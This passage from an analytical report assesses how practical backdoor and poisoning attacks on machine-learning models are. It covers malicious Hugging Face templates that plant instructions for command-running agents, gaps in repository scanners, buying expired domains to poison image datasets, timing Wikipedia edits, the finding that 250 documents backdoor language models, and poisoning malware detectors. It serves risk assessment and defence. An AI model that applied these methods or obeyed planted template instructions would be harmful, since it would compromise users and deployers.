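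Real attackers were using templates by November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Three had templates that inserted false instructions whenever a message contained a common phrase. The instructions targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. The other two began every reply with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack a Windows program hidden in the model file.

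The three triggered templates hide a behaviour until the input contains a particular phrase, but their instructions are readable text stored beside the weights, so a user can find and replace them. A company that fine-tunes the weights into a spam filter would probably not use the template at all.

### What repository scans look for

Published scans give very different impressions of how common malicious models are. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that, by April 2025, the company had flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model has its own repository, those models make up almost 4% of the 1.41 million repositories it scanned. The November 2026 scan found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million.

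Protect AI's scan counted suspicious features, many of which may be harmless. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) retells an earlier case in which the security company JFrog flagged about 100 models, most of which seemed to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users. The November scan instead counted attacks that hide programs or instructions in GGUF files, a format that only 226,310 of the repositories contained. Neither scan estimated how many models have a backdoor in their weights.

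Most of these tools look for harmful code. In its documentation, Hugging Face describes the danger as file formats that can execute arbitrary code, and it has added outside scanners to its own. Even harmful code sometimes gets past them. ReversingLabs notes that Hugging Face's scanner relied on a list of dangerous functions and could not properly read broken files. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a fake model with no weights drew no warning in November 2026, although Hugging Face disabled it the same day.

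Such a scanner would find nothing in a backdoored BERT like the one Shen and colleagues published, because the model has the same structure as an ordinary BERT and needs no extra code. Only the numbers in its weights differ. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that users of open models may never check how the model they received behaves.

Tanveer also tested ways of scanning a model's weights. Comparing an altered copy of Phi-2, a small language model, with a reference copy revealed a large outlier. Another check flagged only one of the two altered blocks of weights. Comparison with a reference copy should work well on a fake presented as an exact copy, but it would help less with a supposed biomedical version of BERT, whose weights would be expected to differ from the original's.

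### Buying part of an image dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and return different pictures from the same addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of pictures.

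The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The purchasable shares are minimums, and the last column converts them into approximate numbers of images.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Images bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
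| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

Schneider and colleagues poisoned about 0.15% of the data to target every class of an image classifier. An attacker with $1,000 could have poisoned that share of the two face datasets but not of the four captioned ones. A larger budget might have been enough for those four, since expired domains hosted more than 0.15% of each dataset, but not every expired domain was for sale.

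The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the training set. Schneider and colleagues needed only 2,000 poisoned images for 1,000 classes, about a hundredth of what $1,000 would have bought in LAION-400M. But their largest training set had 7.8 million images, and LAION-400M is about 50 times bigger. Their experiments don't show whether a few images per class would still work in a dataset that large.

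The attackers in the two studies also have different powers. Schneider and colleagues let theirs change both images and labels, whereas the owner of an expired domain can change only the images. The owner can still create mislabelled examples. To target "teapot", for instance, an attacker can buy a domain containing an image address whose caption already mentions a teapot, then put a picture of a dog with the trigger added at that address. Reaching every class would require suitable captions for each one, and rare ones might be missing from the domains for sale.

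Carlini and colleagues tested a simpler goal on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified a chosen image as the target class 60% of the time. An attacker can therefore do damage without editing captions, but this attack had no reusable trigger and only one target for each chosen image.

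People were still downloading these datasets from the original addresses. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and recorded over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned the datasets this way. In CC-3M, the only domain whose pictures and owner had both changed was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but checked only a few thousand of its roughly four million domains with altered images.

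After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, which let users check that a picture is identical to the original. The attack no longer works on users who check the hashes, so the prices above describe the risk in 2022 and 2023. Strict checking also rejects harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 2.9 million CC-3M images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

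### Timing edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but people who train language models use periodic snapshots of the site. If an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot reaches it, the change stays in that snapshot even after an editor reverses it. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshots follow a regular enough schedule to predict, to within about half an hour, when most pages will be copied. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's pages in a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

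The 6.5% estimate comes from past edits, because testing the attack would have meant vandalising Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues expect editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. The attacker doesn't need to buy anything, and most of the effort is in making many edits without getting blocked.

An outsider couldn't plant NeuBA, POR or UOR by editing Wikipedia, even though it supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's training data. These attacks tie a trigger to a vector by adding a term to the training objective, which editing text can't change. BadPre has the simpler goal of making a model predict random words after a trigger, which looks more achievable through text alone.

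### How much text a language model needs

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested a very similar backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch to find out whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

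The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. If Carlini and colleagues are even roughly right about Wikipedia, an attacker could plausibly place 250 documents.

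The main experiment tested one narrow behaviour, which gives the attacker no choice of output. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German and made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Each trigger still had only one effect, so none of the tests resembles a backdoor that can produce every class.

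Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. As a rough guide, if each behaviour took 250 documents, 1,000 separate behaviours would take 250,000, or about 0.16% of the largest model's training text. The number could be lower if the triggers reinforce one another, as in the image attack, or higher if they interfere.

They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They therefore say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product.

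### Getting files into a malware detector

Antivirus companies get training files from public upload services. An outsider who uploads files to these services controls what the files contain and how many there are, but the company chooses which ones to train on. The company also labels them, for example by running them on an isolated machine or comparing the results of several scanners.

The number of uploads an attacker needs can be written as

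uploads = poisoned files needed ÷ (share selected for training × share labelled as the attacker wants)

In experiments on malware detectors, Yang and colleagues used 100 poisoned apps, and Severi and colleagues used 6,000 poisoned files at their 1% poisoning rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a company selects one upload in 200 for training and labels 90% of the poisoned files as benign. An attacker would then need about 22,000 uploads for Yang's attack and 1.3 million for Severi's. Thousands of files with a shared pattern might also attract attention.

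Those experiments don't measure what share of an attacker's files would be selected for training, because the researchers put the poisoned files straight into the training set. But some of Severi and colleagues' triggers led an unpoisoned neural network to classify benign files as malicious, so the files might not get the labels the attacker needs.

### Whether anyone has found such a backdoor in use

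A brief search found no confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a model in real use, and so no task-agnostic or class-universal one. The search was limited and may have missed a published case, and it did not cover antivirus products.

Even a thorough search for reports of these attacks might find none, because nobody routinely looks for this kind of backdoor. Repository scanners check files for code, and companies check accuracy on clean data, but a good backdoor doesn't change that accuracy. A spam email that gets through because of a trigger looks like an ordinary mistake. A company that discovered the cause might prefer not to publish it. If 100 backdoored models were in use and each had an independent 1% chance of somebody finding and reporting it, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports.

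Such attacks may also be genuinely rare, because criminals have easier ways to profit from a fake model. A program that steals passwords works as soon as somebody runs it, whereas an attacker using a task-agnostic backdoor has to wait until a victim puts the model into service and then find that system.
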